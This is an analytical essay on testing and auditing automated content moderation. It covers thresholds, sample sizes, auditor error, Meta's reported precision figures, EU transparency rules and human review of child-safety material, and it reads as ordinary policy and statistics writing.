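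Bachar and colleagues instead choose their threshold by cost. They try a range of values on a held-out fifth of the training data and settle on the one with the lowest cost before the final test. The method is sound, but they estimate the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, which makes a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. This estimate leaves out harm to anyone whose departure would not cost the business money.

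Very strict targets need large samples even if the software makes no mistakes. Reaching a lower limit of 95% takes 73 correct removals in a row, 99% takes about 380, and 99.8% takes about 1,900. In the child safety example, roughly 99.8% certainty was required before software could ban and report a user on its own. For a rare category in a small language, a platform may never collect that many cases, so it could not show that the software is good enough even if it is.

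The software's decisions to clear posts need testing too. In early 2025, Meta was using LLMs to take posts out of review queues when confidence was high that the posts broke no rule. The same arithmetic applies to a sample of the cleared posts. Authors won't appeal when their posts stay up, so the platform is less likely to hear about mistakes later.

### Running the software without letting it act

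According to Meta's August 2025 EU report on Facebook, the company tests each new matching tool, AI model or limit on how fast accounts can act before fully launching it. The tool logs what it would have done, and reviewers assess the log against current content, not only the historical content used in training. After launch, Meta monitors the number of removals and appeals, and the share of appeals it grants. If the figures look abnormal, its engineers may investigate. For an AI model, they send a sample of recent results to reviewers, or retire the model if it has clearly broken.

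This is the right sequence, but Meta gives no sample sizes, no required accuracy and no definition of "abnormal". Its own figures show why a definition would help. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 41,393 complaints in the EU about posts removed under its cybersecurity rules and restored 38,730 posts, about 94% as many, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. Most people would probably call 94% abnormal, although a restored post was not necessarily removed by mistake and complaints amounted to under 3% of cybersecurity removals.

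A log run should last at least a week, since weekend posts may differ from weekday ones, and the reviewers should not see the software's verdict. Suppose they judge 400 posts that the software would have removed for scoring above 0.97, and find nine mistakes. The lower limit for precision is 95.8%, so the threshold passes on posts that were not used to choose it. But if four of the nine mistakes were among 40 posts in one language, precision in that language was 90%, with a lower limit of 77%. The platform can launch in the other languages and leave posts in that language to reviewers.

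People can also choose the topics on which software may act on its own. Lai and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers pick keywords for which they trusted a model, then let the model flag only comments containing those words. Precision was higher than when the model worked without the keywords. When the model had been trained on data unlike the comments it had to judge, the keywords still helped, but not enough to beat simple keyword rules.

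A log cannot show how users will react to removals. Spammers have no reason to change their wording until their posts start disappearing, so the platform should first launch the software on perhaps a tenth of the traffic. It should also write down beforehand what would make it stop. Reviewers could check 200 removals a day and switch the software off if 20 or more are wrong. If precision were exactly 95%, this rule would trigger a shutdown by chance about once a year. If the error rate doubled to 10%, reviewers would have about a 90% chance of catching the change within three days.

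Three days is too long to wait when a fault is serious, so the rule also needs a faster trigger. If the log led the platform to expect 3,000 removals a day and the software has made 6,000 by noon, the platform should stop it before anyone labels the posts. Such a trigger might have caught the bug that more than doubled Meta's wrong removals in late 2025, if the extra mistakes also raised total removals. Once the software runs on all traffic, the daily check serves as the random audit.

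### Changed rules and bad hashes

Passing the test does not show that a classifier can apply a rule written afterwards. If a platform decides to allow an insult that it used to remove, its old labels for that insult become wrong, and the classifier may still be perfectly calibrated to the old rule. Past decisions can also remain in force after the rule behind them is abolished. In December 2025 Meta said that its continuing review of banned accounts would check, among other things, that it was not enforcing abolished policies against them.

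An LLM that reads the policy can adapt to a new rule without retraining, but the platform still has to test it again. In Hu's experiments, rewording the instruction changed whether a model leaned towards false alarms or misses in one of 12 tests, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed it in four. Platforms should therefore test even a small edit to the prompt as they would new software.

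Hash matching repeats an error across every copy of a file, so even a nearly perfect list can take down many innocent posts. For example, a list might have 10,000 entries, one of which is wrong. In a month, the 9,999 good entries lead to 200,000 correct removals. The bad entry is a news photograph that goes viral, and the software deletes 50,000 copies of it. Although 99.99% of the entries are correct, the precision of the removals is 80%.

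Testing a sample of entries would almost certainly miss that photograph, because it is one in 10,000. Sampling removals would find it at once, since it accounts for a fifth of them, but only after the damage had begun. It is better to have two people approve each new entry and to run it against last week's posts in log mode. If an entry for a supposedly obscure abuse image matches thousands of posts from news organisations, someone should check it again. When the platform deletes a bad entry, it also has to restore every copy it removed and lift any penalties that followed, because most of the affected users will not have appealed. If companies share the list, each of them has to do this.

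### Meta's higher bar since January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would require much higher confidence from its automated filters before they removed anything on its platforms. The filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would wait for somebody to report milder ones before acting. He acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

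According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta switched off the automated systems that erred too often and gave other classifiers more signals. It also raised thresholds and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removal. For teenagers, it kept hiding milder harms such as bullying without waiting for a report.

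Meta said that this had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis", but gave no method, sample size or weekly figures for it. In December 2025 Meta explained how it estimates precision from labelled samples, but it did not say that the earlier figure came from the same method.

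It is unclear whether the 75% refers to the number of mistakes or to their share of removals. If a platform makes a million removals a week and 15% are wrong, it makes 150,000 mistakes. It can cut them to 37,500 by reducing the error rate to 3.75%, or by removing only 250,000 posts and still getting 15% of them wrong.

eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, while actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, and Social Media Today both argue that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

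The later precision figures give this objection some support. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta put global precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to about 10% and 13% of removals were wrong. If the error rate had fallen by three quarters from the 10–20% of December 2024, it would have been between 2.5% and 5%. The 75% claim covers only the United States, so these global figures don't contradict it. Still, my guess is that much of the improvement came from removing fewer posts.

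Fewer removals aren't necessarily bad, since a higher threshold is meant to reduce them. The change does good if the posts left up are mostly innocent. Judging that would require knowing the software's recall before and after the change, but Meta publishes prevalence instead. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes were part of the reason. An increase of 0.01 percentage points in the prevalence of bullying means 100,000 more views of it per billion views.

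By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook had reached 0.20–0.21%. The thresholds may account for only part of that, because Meta changed how reviewers label its samples in 2025 and attributes the latest rise to real-world events.

Prevalence also doesn't show who has to do the reporting. According to Social Media Today, the rate at which Meta found bullying before users reported it fell by 20% over three quarters. When the software acts only after a report, somebody has to see the post first, and with bullying that may well be its target.

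## Checking automated removals by random audit

The daily check of 200 removals works as an alarm, but it is too small to measure precision well. If the software is right 95% of the time, one day's sample can easily give an estimate anywhere from 92% to 98%. After about nine days, the platform has re-judged 1,825 removals, and the combined estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure. A random audit is this longer measurement, and the platform has to continue it for as long as the software removes posts, because the posts, the rules and the software all change.

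### Drawing and judging the sample

The platform first has to define which decisions the audit covers. "Automated removals of Facebook posts in the EU in March" is clear enough, but "our enforcement" could include fake accounts, adverts and demotions, which all have different error rates. The platform should also specify how to count copies. If 300 copies of a meme were removed, an audit should usually count all 300 removals, because each one affected a user, though it makes sense to count the meme once when testing a classifier.

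Every removal needs the same chance of selection, or at least a known one. A sample taken only from appeals, or from the queue on Monday morning, would describe only those cases. The platform can simply give each removal a random number between 0 and 1 when it happens. If it expects a million removals and wants to audit 1,825, it picks those with a number below 0.001825. It should save a copy of the post and the surrounding conversation immediately, because the author may delete the account before anyone reviews the removal.

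The auditors should not know what the software decided. That is difficult if every item they review is a removal, so the platform should mix in posts that stayed up, which it needs to check anyway. Auditors also need the rule that applied when the post was removed. If the platform has since relaxed that rule, removing a post that broke the old version was not a mistake.

Two auditors judge each item separately, and an experienced adjudicator decides when they disagree. The auditors should record whether the post broke a rule and, if so, which one. If the software removes a scam as hate speech, the removal is right, but the user who posted it gets the wrong explanation and perhaps the wrong penalty.

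Suppose 91 of the 1,825 removals were wrong. The platform should restore those posts and lift any penalties, but the same error rate across the full million would mean about 50,000 wrong removals, most of which nobody has reviewed. Staff therefore have to find what the 91 have in common, perhaps a phrase, a bad hash or a narrow band of scores, and re-check every removal that shares it. As with the tests before launch, the platform should decide in advance how bad a result would make it raise the threshold or return the category to reviewers.

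### How many removals to check

The usual formula for the sample size is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected precision, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.95 and e at 0.01, n comes to 1,825. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many items, about 7,300. Lower precision also needs a bigger sample, about 3,460 items for a one-point margin if only 90% of removals are correct. The total number of removals hardly matters, so 1,825 items serve a platform with a hundred million removals as well as one with a million.

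Smaller samples can be enough if the platform only wants to rule out a high error rate. If 300 random removals contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a sample that size would have only about a 5% chance of containing none if the rate were 1%. One mistake among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The formula used earlier for choosing thresholds requires about 380 removals with no mistakes for the same 1% limit, because it allows a smaller chance of underestimating the error rate.

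### Small languages

A language with 0.2% of all removals gets about four items in a sample of 1,825. Even if half the removals in that language were wrong, there would be a 6% chance that all four looked fine. The platform should therefore draw a separate sample for each language, which statisticians call stratified sampling, and then weight each result by the language's share of removals. Here is an invented example with a million removals:

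| Language | Removals | Sample | Wrong in sample | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700,000 | 600 | 24 | 96% |
| B | 298,000 | 600 | 36 | 94% |
| C | 2,000 | 600 | 120 | 80% |

Pooling the samples gives a precision of 90%, which is far too low, because a third of the sample comes from a language with almost no removals. Weighting each language by its share of removals gives 0.70 × 96% + 0.298 × 94% + 0.002 × 80%, or 95.4%. The margin of error for the overall figure grows slightly, from about 1.0 to 1.2 points, but the platform learns that one removal in five is wrong in language C, which it couldn't have seen from the overall figure.

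Auditing 600 items in each of the EU's 24 official languages means checking 14,400 items. If two auditors each spend 30 seconds on every item, the audit takes 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour shifts. Repeating it for each of 14 harm categories takes 420 shifts, which three or four people could complete in half a year. Finding auditors who speak each language is harder than paying them. The Maltese audit, for example, needs three Maltese speakers (two auditors and an adjudicator), and Meta listed one Maltese reviewer in early 2025.

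### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors' own mistakes can make the software look much less accurate than it is. Suppose auditors confirm 95% of correct removals and catch 90% of wrong ones. If the software's true precision is 95%, they confirm 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25% of the sample, and also pass a tenth of the wrong removals, another 0.5%. The measured precision is then 90.75%, which implies an error rate of 9.25%, almost twice the true rate of 5%. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this bias.

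If the platform knows how often its auditors err, it can correct the result:

true precision = (measured precision − m) / (c − m),

where c is the share of correct removals that auditors confirm and m is the share of wrong removals that they miss. In the example, (0.9075 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) gives back 0.95. The platform can estimate c and m by slipping in posts whose status a panel of experts has already settled. The correction has a price, because the margin for 1,825 items goes up from 1.3 to 1.6 points, and further if c and m are themselves rough estimates.

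Auditors' mistakes can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If auditors can see the software's decision and tend to agree with it, they might confirm 99% of correct removals but catch only half of the wrong ones. They would then measure a true precision of 85% as almost 92%.

Two auditors and an adjudicator remove most of the problem if their mistakes are independent. With the error rates in the first example, a true precision of 95% is measured as about 94.5%, and the adjudicator reviews only one item in ten. But if all three learned the same wrong reading of a rule, they will agree and the audit will miss the error. The best protection is an occasional re-check by the people who wrote the rule.

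### Posts that the software left up

Precision doesn't measure how many violations the software missed. A platform could get close to 100% precision by removing only the most obvious spam, so it also has to sample the posts that stayed up.

This takes many more items, because violations are rare among those posts. Suppose the software correctly removed 950,000 posts and left up 200 million. Auditors judge a random 10,000 of the posts left up and find 10 violations, or 0.1%. That implies about 200,000 misses and a recall of 83%. Because the auditors found only 10 violations, the margin of error is about 124,000 misses in either direction, so recall could be anywhere from 75% to 93%.

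Using the software's scores to choose the sample can give a more precise estimate from the same number of posts. Suppose 2 million of the posts scored fairly high without reaching the threshold, and 8% of these are violations, while only 0.02% of the other 198 million are. If auditors judge 2,000 posts from the first group and 8,000 from the second, and the platform weights the results by the size of each group, the margin of error falls to about 66,000 and the range for recall narrows to 78–88%. Skipping the low-scoring posts to save money would be a mistake, because a classifier that hasn't been trained on a new slang term for a drug will give low scores to posts that use it.

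### Why appeals are not enough

Users point out mistakes when they appeal, but appeals can't replace a random audit because the people who appeal are not a random sample, and the share who do varies a lot by category. The following rates come from Meta's counts for Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Category | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints | Restored per 100 removals |
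|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3.6 | 27 | 1.0 |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 23.0 | 17 | 4.0 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 13.7 | 55 | 7.6 |
| Violent and graphic content | 35.6 | 22 | 7.9 |

(Some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals, so the rates are approximate.)

More than half of the complaints about nudity removals led to the content being restored. About 8% of nudity removals were wrong if none of the users who didn't complain had a good case, and about 55% were wrong if those users had a good case as often as the ones who complained. The true rate is probably much closer to 8%, because users who know they broke the rule have less reason to complain, but complaints alone are not enough to determine how close. The same reasoning gives a range of 1% to 27% for spam.

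The overturn rate also depends on the complaints process. If a platform hides the appeal button or its appeal reviewers get stricter, the rate falls and the software seems to improve. Similarly, the number of harmful posts that users report depends on how easy it is to report them. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) covers the European Commission's view that Facebook and Instagram had no easy way to flag illegal content such as child sexual abuse and terrorist material. If that is right, a low number of reports would be a poor measure of how much of this content was there.

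Meta's overturn rate of 4.1% is well below the error rates of about 10% and 13% that its first precision figures implied for Facebook and Instagram, but comparing them doesn't show what share of mistakes appeals caught. The 4.1% covers everything Meta's software acted on across the two platforms in the EU in the first half of 2025, with reversals counted until the end of July. The precision figures cover content removals worldwide in the third quarter, and Meta defines them over all removals, whether or not a person took part.

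The lowest rate that Meta gives for any language is 5.9%, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%, so the combined rate of 4.1% can't be an average of them. The rates by language cover only ordinary Facebook posts. The combined rate must also include something with a lower rate, perhaps fake accounts, whose owners rarely have grounds to contest a removal.

Automated removals in Italian deserve a separate audit. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at most 77% of these removals were right. But Meta notes that some reversals don't correct an error and some errors are never reversed, so the true share could be higher or lower. Auditing a random sample of 600 would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

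### Meta's precision figures

From the third quarter of 2025 to the end of June 2026, Meta's global precision rose by about one point on Facebook, to 91%, and by about five points on Instagram, to 92%. If the two Instagram figures are comparable, the share of removals there that were wrong fell by more than a third.

Meta gives no sample sizes or margins of error with these headline figures. If it had used 1,825 items each time, the margin for a change would be about two points, so chance could explain the rise on Facebook but not the one on Instagram. A real rise in precision can also come from removing less content. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding by Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Most of that period came before the rise in precision, and the figure covers only the EU, so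 the cut may explain little of the change.

The company also reports its mistakes as a share of everything people post, at less than 0.1%. This sounds much better than one removal in ten, though it describes the same mistakes. With 200 billion posts in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals.

An average over several months can hide a short but serious failure, such as the bug of late 2025. Meta did not say how many days that bug lasted or how many posts it affected. Suppose a platform normally makes a million removals a day, 100,000 of them wrong, and a bug adds another 100,000 wrong removals on each of three days. Precision for the quarter would drop from 90.0% to 89.7%, which is probably too small a change to see even in a sample of several thousand removals.

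A daily sample of 200 is much more likely to catch the bug. It would normally contain about 20 mistakes, and about 36 during the bug. With an alarm set at 33 mistakes, the platform would catch the bug on the first day about three times in four, with roughly one false alarm a year. The quarterly figure and the daily alarm serve different purposes, so a platform needs both.

Measured prevalence can change because reviewers label samples differently, even if the content stays the same. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and for violent and graphic content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training and new workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. In the next quarter, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta again attributed the rise to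 training.

Figures this small are very sensitive to labelling errors. If the true prevalence is 0.11% and better training cuts the share of violations that reviewers miss from 40% to 10%, the measured prevalence rises from 0.066% to 0.099%, although nothing on the platform has changed. Overly strict training can produce almost the same figure. If the true prevalence is 0.06%, reviewers who catch 90% of violations but wrongly flag one innocent view in 2,000 would measure 0.10%.

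A simple safeguard is to keep a few thousand old items, some of them violations, and have each new group of reviewers relabel them without knowing they are old. The difference between the old and new labels shows how much of a change comes from the reviewers. This would also help with precision, because reviewers who call more posts violations will also confirm more removals. If the people who label removals received the same training, it may account for part of Instagram's rise from 87% to 92%, but Meta has not said whether they did.

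### Letting AI do the measuring

In March 2026 Meta said that it was using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. A model can label far more items than people can, which matters when one view in a thousand is a violation. Using a model also reduces the amount of distressing material that reviewers see, and an unchanged model applies the same standard every quarter.

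The model may make the same mistakes as the software it is measuring. Suppose 0.10% of views are of violating content, and a new model detects 70% of it. If the platform removes everything the model detects, true prevalence falls to 0.03%. If the same model then measures prevalence, its estimate will be zero, because it cannot detect the violating content that remains. An audit of precision would fail in the same way, since the model would mostly classify the content it removed as violating again.

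It is unclear how much this applies to Meta. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits LLMs with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views by closing gaps in enforcement. Given the March announcement, AI may also have helped produce those percentages. Meta has not said whether it uses the same models for enforcement and measurement, or how many of the labels people check. The fall may be real, but it would be stronger evidence if it had been measured by people who did not know what the software had decided.

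AI labels can still be useful if people re-label a random sample of them. For example, a model might label 93% of 20,000 removals as correct. People then judge a random 1,000 of these without seeing the model's labels, and find 90% correct, compared with the model's 93% for the same 1,000. The platform subtracts this three-point difference from the model's overall result and reports 90%. If people and the model disagree on 5% of items, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to label about 1,700 removals to get the same margin, so the model saves roughly 700 human labels, but the estimate still depends on the 1,000 that people provide.

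Meta's checking also raises a question of independence, because the company writes the rules, runs the software, trains the reviewers, draws the samples and publishes the results. Outside auditors examine Meta every year under the DSA, and the company publishes their reports and its responses in *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. The checks would be considerably better if these auditors drew their own sample of removals and had their own people judge it.

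### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires the largest platforms to publish error figures in the EU in a common format. They must report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, with separate rows for each type of system and a breakdown by official language. Violations that are only in images don't count towards any language. Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures and estimate how much violating content users see, for example as a share of views. Reporting the accuracy of their human reviewers is optional.

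These are the right quantities to ask for, and recall in particular was missing from most earlier reports. But the instructions for these figures set no minimum sample size, margin of error or common population, so two platforms can follow them and still measure different things. The first reports, which cover the second half of 2025, suggest that this happened. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures of the eight largest social media platforms.

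| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post up. On a platform where nearly every post follows the rules, accuracy can be close to 100% even if the software misses many violations. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules and the software catches 520 of them while wrongly removing 22 others, its recall is 52% and its accuracy is 99.95%. Facebook's software could therefore have missed almost half of the violations and still received its perfect accuracy score.

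Some of the figures cannot describe the platform as a whole. For any one set of posts, accuracy is at least 1/(1/precision + 1/recall − 1), and it equals that minimum only if the set contains no innocent posts that the software left up. TikTok reported an accuracy of 0.918, and its minimum is 0.917. Either its accuracy, precision and recall describe different sets of posts, or it tested its software almost entirely on violations and wrongly removed posts, in which case its recall is weak evidence of how many violations the software catches among ordinary uploads. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 0.84, below its minimum of about 0.90, so its three figures cannot all cover the same decisions.

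YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is the strangest, since it would mean that the software caught only about one violation in 670. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content in the EU on its own initiative in those six months. If software took even half of them, that recall would imply more than 8 billion violations, so YouTube probably measured something else.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and in the new format its accuracy for the second half was 91.8%. The software is unlikely to have got that much worse in six months, so the definition probably changed. Facebook's new figure is also hard to reconcile with its old ones. A precision of 96% means that 4% of automated removals were wrong, but six months earlier users had got at least 5.9% of them reversed in every language. Perhaps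 the software improved, or many of the reversed removals had been correct.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which is a poor substitute because a Russian-language post in Estonia would count as Estonian. Pinterest gave no breakdown, and the paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn.

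Researchers can at least compare platforms' transparency reports with the DSA Transparency Database, which should describe the same decisions. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents such checks as a benefit of the new common categories. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with 630 million database entries and found large gaps for some platforms. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, Facebook's counts were close, with 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. TikTok reported 259 million but had only 169 million in the database. YouTube had fewer than 200,000 entries for its 30 million actions on user content.

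The two sources also differ on automation, which matters more for an audit. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated, so an auditor could not use the database to draw a random sample of Facebook's fully automated removals. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it made the decisions almost as soon as the posts appeared.

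Even with a correct list, an outside auditor could count removals but not re-judge them, because the entries describe only the decisions and do not lead back to the posts. Published figures may also change, as when Snap replaced the February original of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) with a second version on 1 April. To verify a platform's precision, a regulator would need the complete list of automated removals, the right to choose the sample, and stored copies of the posts.

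## Reviewing child safety content before action

Random audits catch mistakes only after they have affected users, so the usual advice for child safety content is that a person should review it before the platform acts. But the platform may act in several steps, such as hiding an image within a second of upload, permanently deleting it an hour later, banning the account the next day and then reporting the user to the authorities. Requiring human review before the report is a modest demand, but requiring it before the image is hidden leaves suspected abuse online while it waits in a queue.

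The material varies as much as the actions. Reviewers see copies of files that experts have already judged to be CSAM, new images nobody has judged, AI-generated images, sexual approaches to children in messages, and legal family or medical photographs. Software can determine a lot about some of these and very little about others.

### What software can establish

Copies of known CSAM need the least judgement. A cryptographic hash finds only identical files, so it misses a picture that has been cropped or resized. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little, so it also finds altered copies, but it occasionally matches two different pictures. A match shows that a file is identical or very similar to one on the list. A person judged that the listed file showed abuse before adding it. A reviewer who looks at a match can catch a file listed by mistake or a chance resemblance,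 but if the list is well kept, the reviewer will mostly confirm the earlier decision.

Nobody has made that decision for a new image. A classifier can estimate the likelihood that the picture shows nudity and that the person in it is a child. Neither a classifier nor a reviewer can check the person's age, but a reviewer can consider the pose, the setting, the caption and what else the account has posted. These details can affect whether an image is illegal. In the UK, an image of a child may be illegal because it is indecent, even if it shows no sexual activity, according to Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, published this draft before it issued the code in February 2025.

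AI-generated images increase the share of material that is new. An offender can generate an image that is on no list, and another as soon as somebody lists the first. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025. Fabricated images can evidently meet that definition, so a British reviewer doesn't have to prove that an image is a real photograph before removing it. The distinction matters more after removal, because if someone has altered a photograph of a real girl, there is a victim to find, and she may be facing blackmail. A reviewer might notice a clue to who she is, such as a school badge, that a classifier isn't designed to detect.

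Grooming, in which an adult builds up contact with a child to abuse them, happens over a whole conversation that may not contain a single illegal message. "Don't tell your mum" may come from a groomer or from an older brother planning a birthday party. Software can use the ages on the two accounts, how many unfamiliar children the adult has messaged, and how quickly the conversation turns sexual. A human reviewer can read the whole conversation and recognise when it is innocent, but this means a stranger reads a child's private messages. According to Ofcom, Meta plans to use AI to detect likely sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers in Instagram direct messages and report the offending accounts to NCMEC.

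Hiding a message does little good once the child has read it, so the useful early step is to stop further contact. Some measures can do this without detecting grooming first. For services with a significant risk of grooming, Ofcom's draft code recommends that children's accounts should not appear as suggested contacts by default, and that only people a child has connected with should be able to message them. Snap has agreed to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended measures against grooming for UK users.

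Lawful photographs of naked children, such as a toddler in the bath or a rash that a parent photographs for a doctor, are hard for software to classify because they can contain everything it is designed to detect. Software can identify the nudity, but not who took the picture or why. A reviewer can often work this out from the rest of the album or the conversation, though perhaps not if the picture arrives alone.

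Reviewers should also record separately whether an image breaks the platform's rules and whether it is likely to be illegal. Facebook's category covers child nudity as well as exploitation and abuse, so Facebook may be right to remove a bath photograph under its rules even if the image gives no reason to suspect the parent. If the form has only one box, marked "child safety", whoever handles the case next can't tell whether the reviewer thought the image was likely to be illegal.

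### Hide first or look first

Automatic removal is the fastest way to handle copies of known abuse images. Platforms can block a match without a reviewer having to view it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The case for this is strong because somebody has already judged the image, every further viewing harms the child again, and another look is unpleasant for the reviewer and will rarely change the result.

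The main danger is a bad entry on the list, and a platform can guard against it with little work by having a person review the first match for each entry. In the earlier example, a list of 10,000 entries led to 250,000 removals in a month, of which 50,000 were copies of one innocent news photograph. Reviewing first matches would take at most 10,000 reviews, or 4% of the total, and would have stopped the photograph's removal after one copy. The platform would still have to sample later matches, because some could be different pictures that happen to resemble a listed file.

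Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) propose a rule of this kind for intimate images of adults that were shared without consent. The rule covers hashes that entered a database before anyone had confirmed that the image was abusive. The platform should review the first match with such a hash, and may then remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. If it changes its perceptual matching settings, the next match counts as a first match again. Hashes on CSAM lists should be more reliable, because the people who run the lists are supposed to check each image before adding it.

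A provisional hold suits new images suspected of showing child abuse. The software hides the image at once, and a person soon decides whether to delete or restore it. This prevents people from seeing an abusive image while it awaits review, but it can also temporarily hide an innocent one, such as a family's beach photo. The review must be quick, because a hold that lasts three weeks, for example while the only Maltese reviewer is away, is effectively a removal. The platform should therefore set a deadline for each hold and decide beforehand what happens when it passes. For example, high-scoring images could stay hidden and go to a senior reviewer while the others are restored. The platform should also tell the user that the image is under review, without accusing them of anything.

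A milder version restricts only recommendations. In *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025), Ofcom proposed that platforms stop recommending material that shows signs of being illegal until someone has reviewed it. The poster's followers can still find the material, but the platform's algorithm no longer spreads it. That may be proportionate for an ambiguous picture of a clothed teenager, but it is far too weak for a suspected image of abuse, because followers could still see it.

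The alternative is to leave content visible until a person has reviewed it. Innocent users then keep access while they wait, which can matter to a parent who needs a doctor's opinion on a picture that night. Hiding an image also warns an offender that it has been noticed. If the image is in private storage that only its owner can open, waiting for a reviewer exposes it to nobody else, and human review before action is probably the better design.

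On a public feed, the harm grows the longer review takes. Suppose an image gets 100 views an hour. If the reviewer decides in three minutes, the median time Snap reports from detecting child sexual exploitation to final action, five people will see it. If the decision takes 9.2 hours, Facebook's median for notices from users, 920 people will see it, and any of them may save a copy that the platform can't remove. The hold prevents these views from the moment of detection. If the software scans images before publishing them, nobody sees them at all.

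A sensible division of work might look like this:

| Material | Before anyone has looked | Final decision on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of known CSAM | Software removes it | Automatic, but people check first matches and a sample of the rest |
| New suspected image, AI-generated or not | Software hides it if the score is high enough | A person deletes or restores it |
| Possible grooming | Software limits contact between the two accounts | A person reads the conversation |
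| Family or medical photograph | Software may hide it by mistake | A person restores it, or removes it under a nudity rule without alleging a crime |

Account bans and reports to the authorities are separate decisions, and a person should make them even when the removal was automatic.

### One hundred million images a day

The number of innocent images a hold would hide depends on the false positive rate, the share of innocent images that the software flags. New abuse images are so rare that false positives can far outnumber them even when the rate seems negligible.

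Suppose users upload 100 million images a day, of which 1,000 are new violations, and the classifier catches 90% of those.

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent images flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |
| Shifts needed at 500 reviews each | About 200 | 4 |

A classifier that clears 99.9% of innocent images is therefore wrong about more than 99% of the images it flags. If the platform holds everything flagged, it hides about 111 innocent images for each violation, compared with about one using the better classifier. A platform with the weaker classifier should hold only the images with the highest scores, even though some violations will stay visible while they wait for review.

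A company with thousands of reviewers could fill 200 shifts a day, but a small photo-sharing site could not. Even at a large company, review quality may suffer, because reviewers who press "innocent" more than a hundred times for every real case may start to press it automatically. If tired reviewers cleared a tenth of the violations they saw, 90 abuse images would go back up each day, in addition to the 100 the classifier missed.

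One remedy is to add a slower, more accurate model to recheck only the images the first one flags. If it dismisses 95% of the innocent images and keeps 98% of the violations, reviewers receive about 5,000 innocent images and 882 violations. Reviewing them takes 12 shifts instead of 200, and precision rises to 15%. The second model will perform worse if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if both were trained on the same labels.

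Precision also depends on how common violations are on a service. If there were 100 violations a day instead of 1,000, the better classifier's precision would fall from 47% to 8%. On a file-sharing service where 1% of images are abusive, even the weaker classifier would reach 90% precision, since a million images would produce 9,000 correct flags and 990 false ones.

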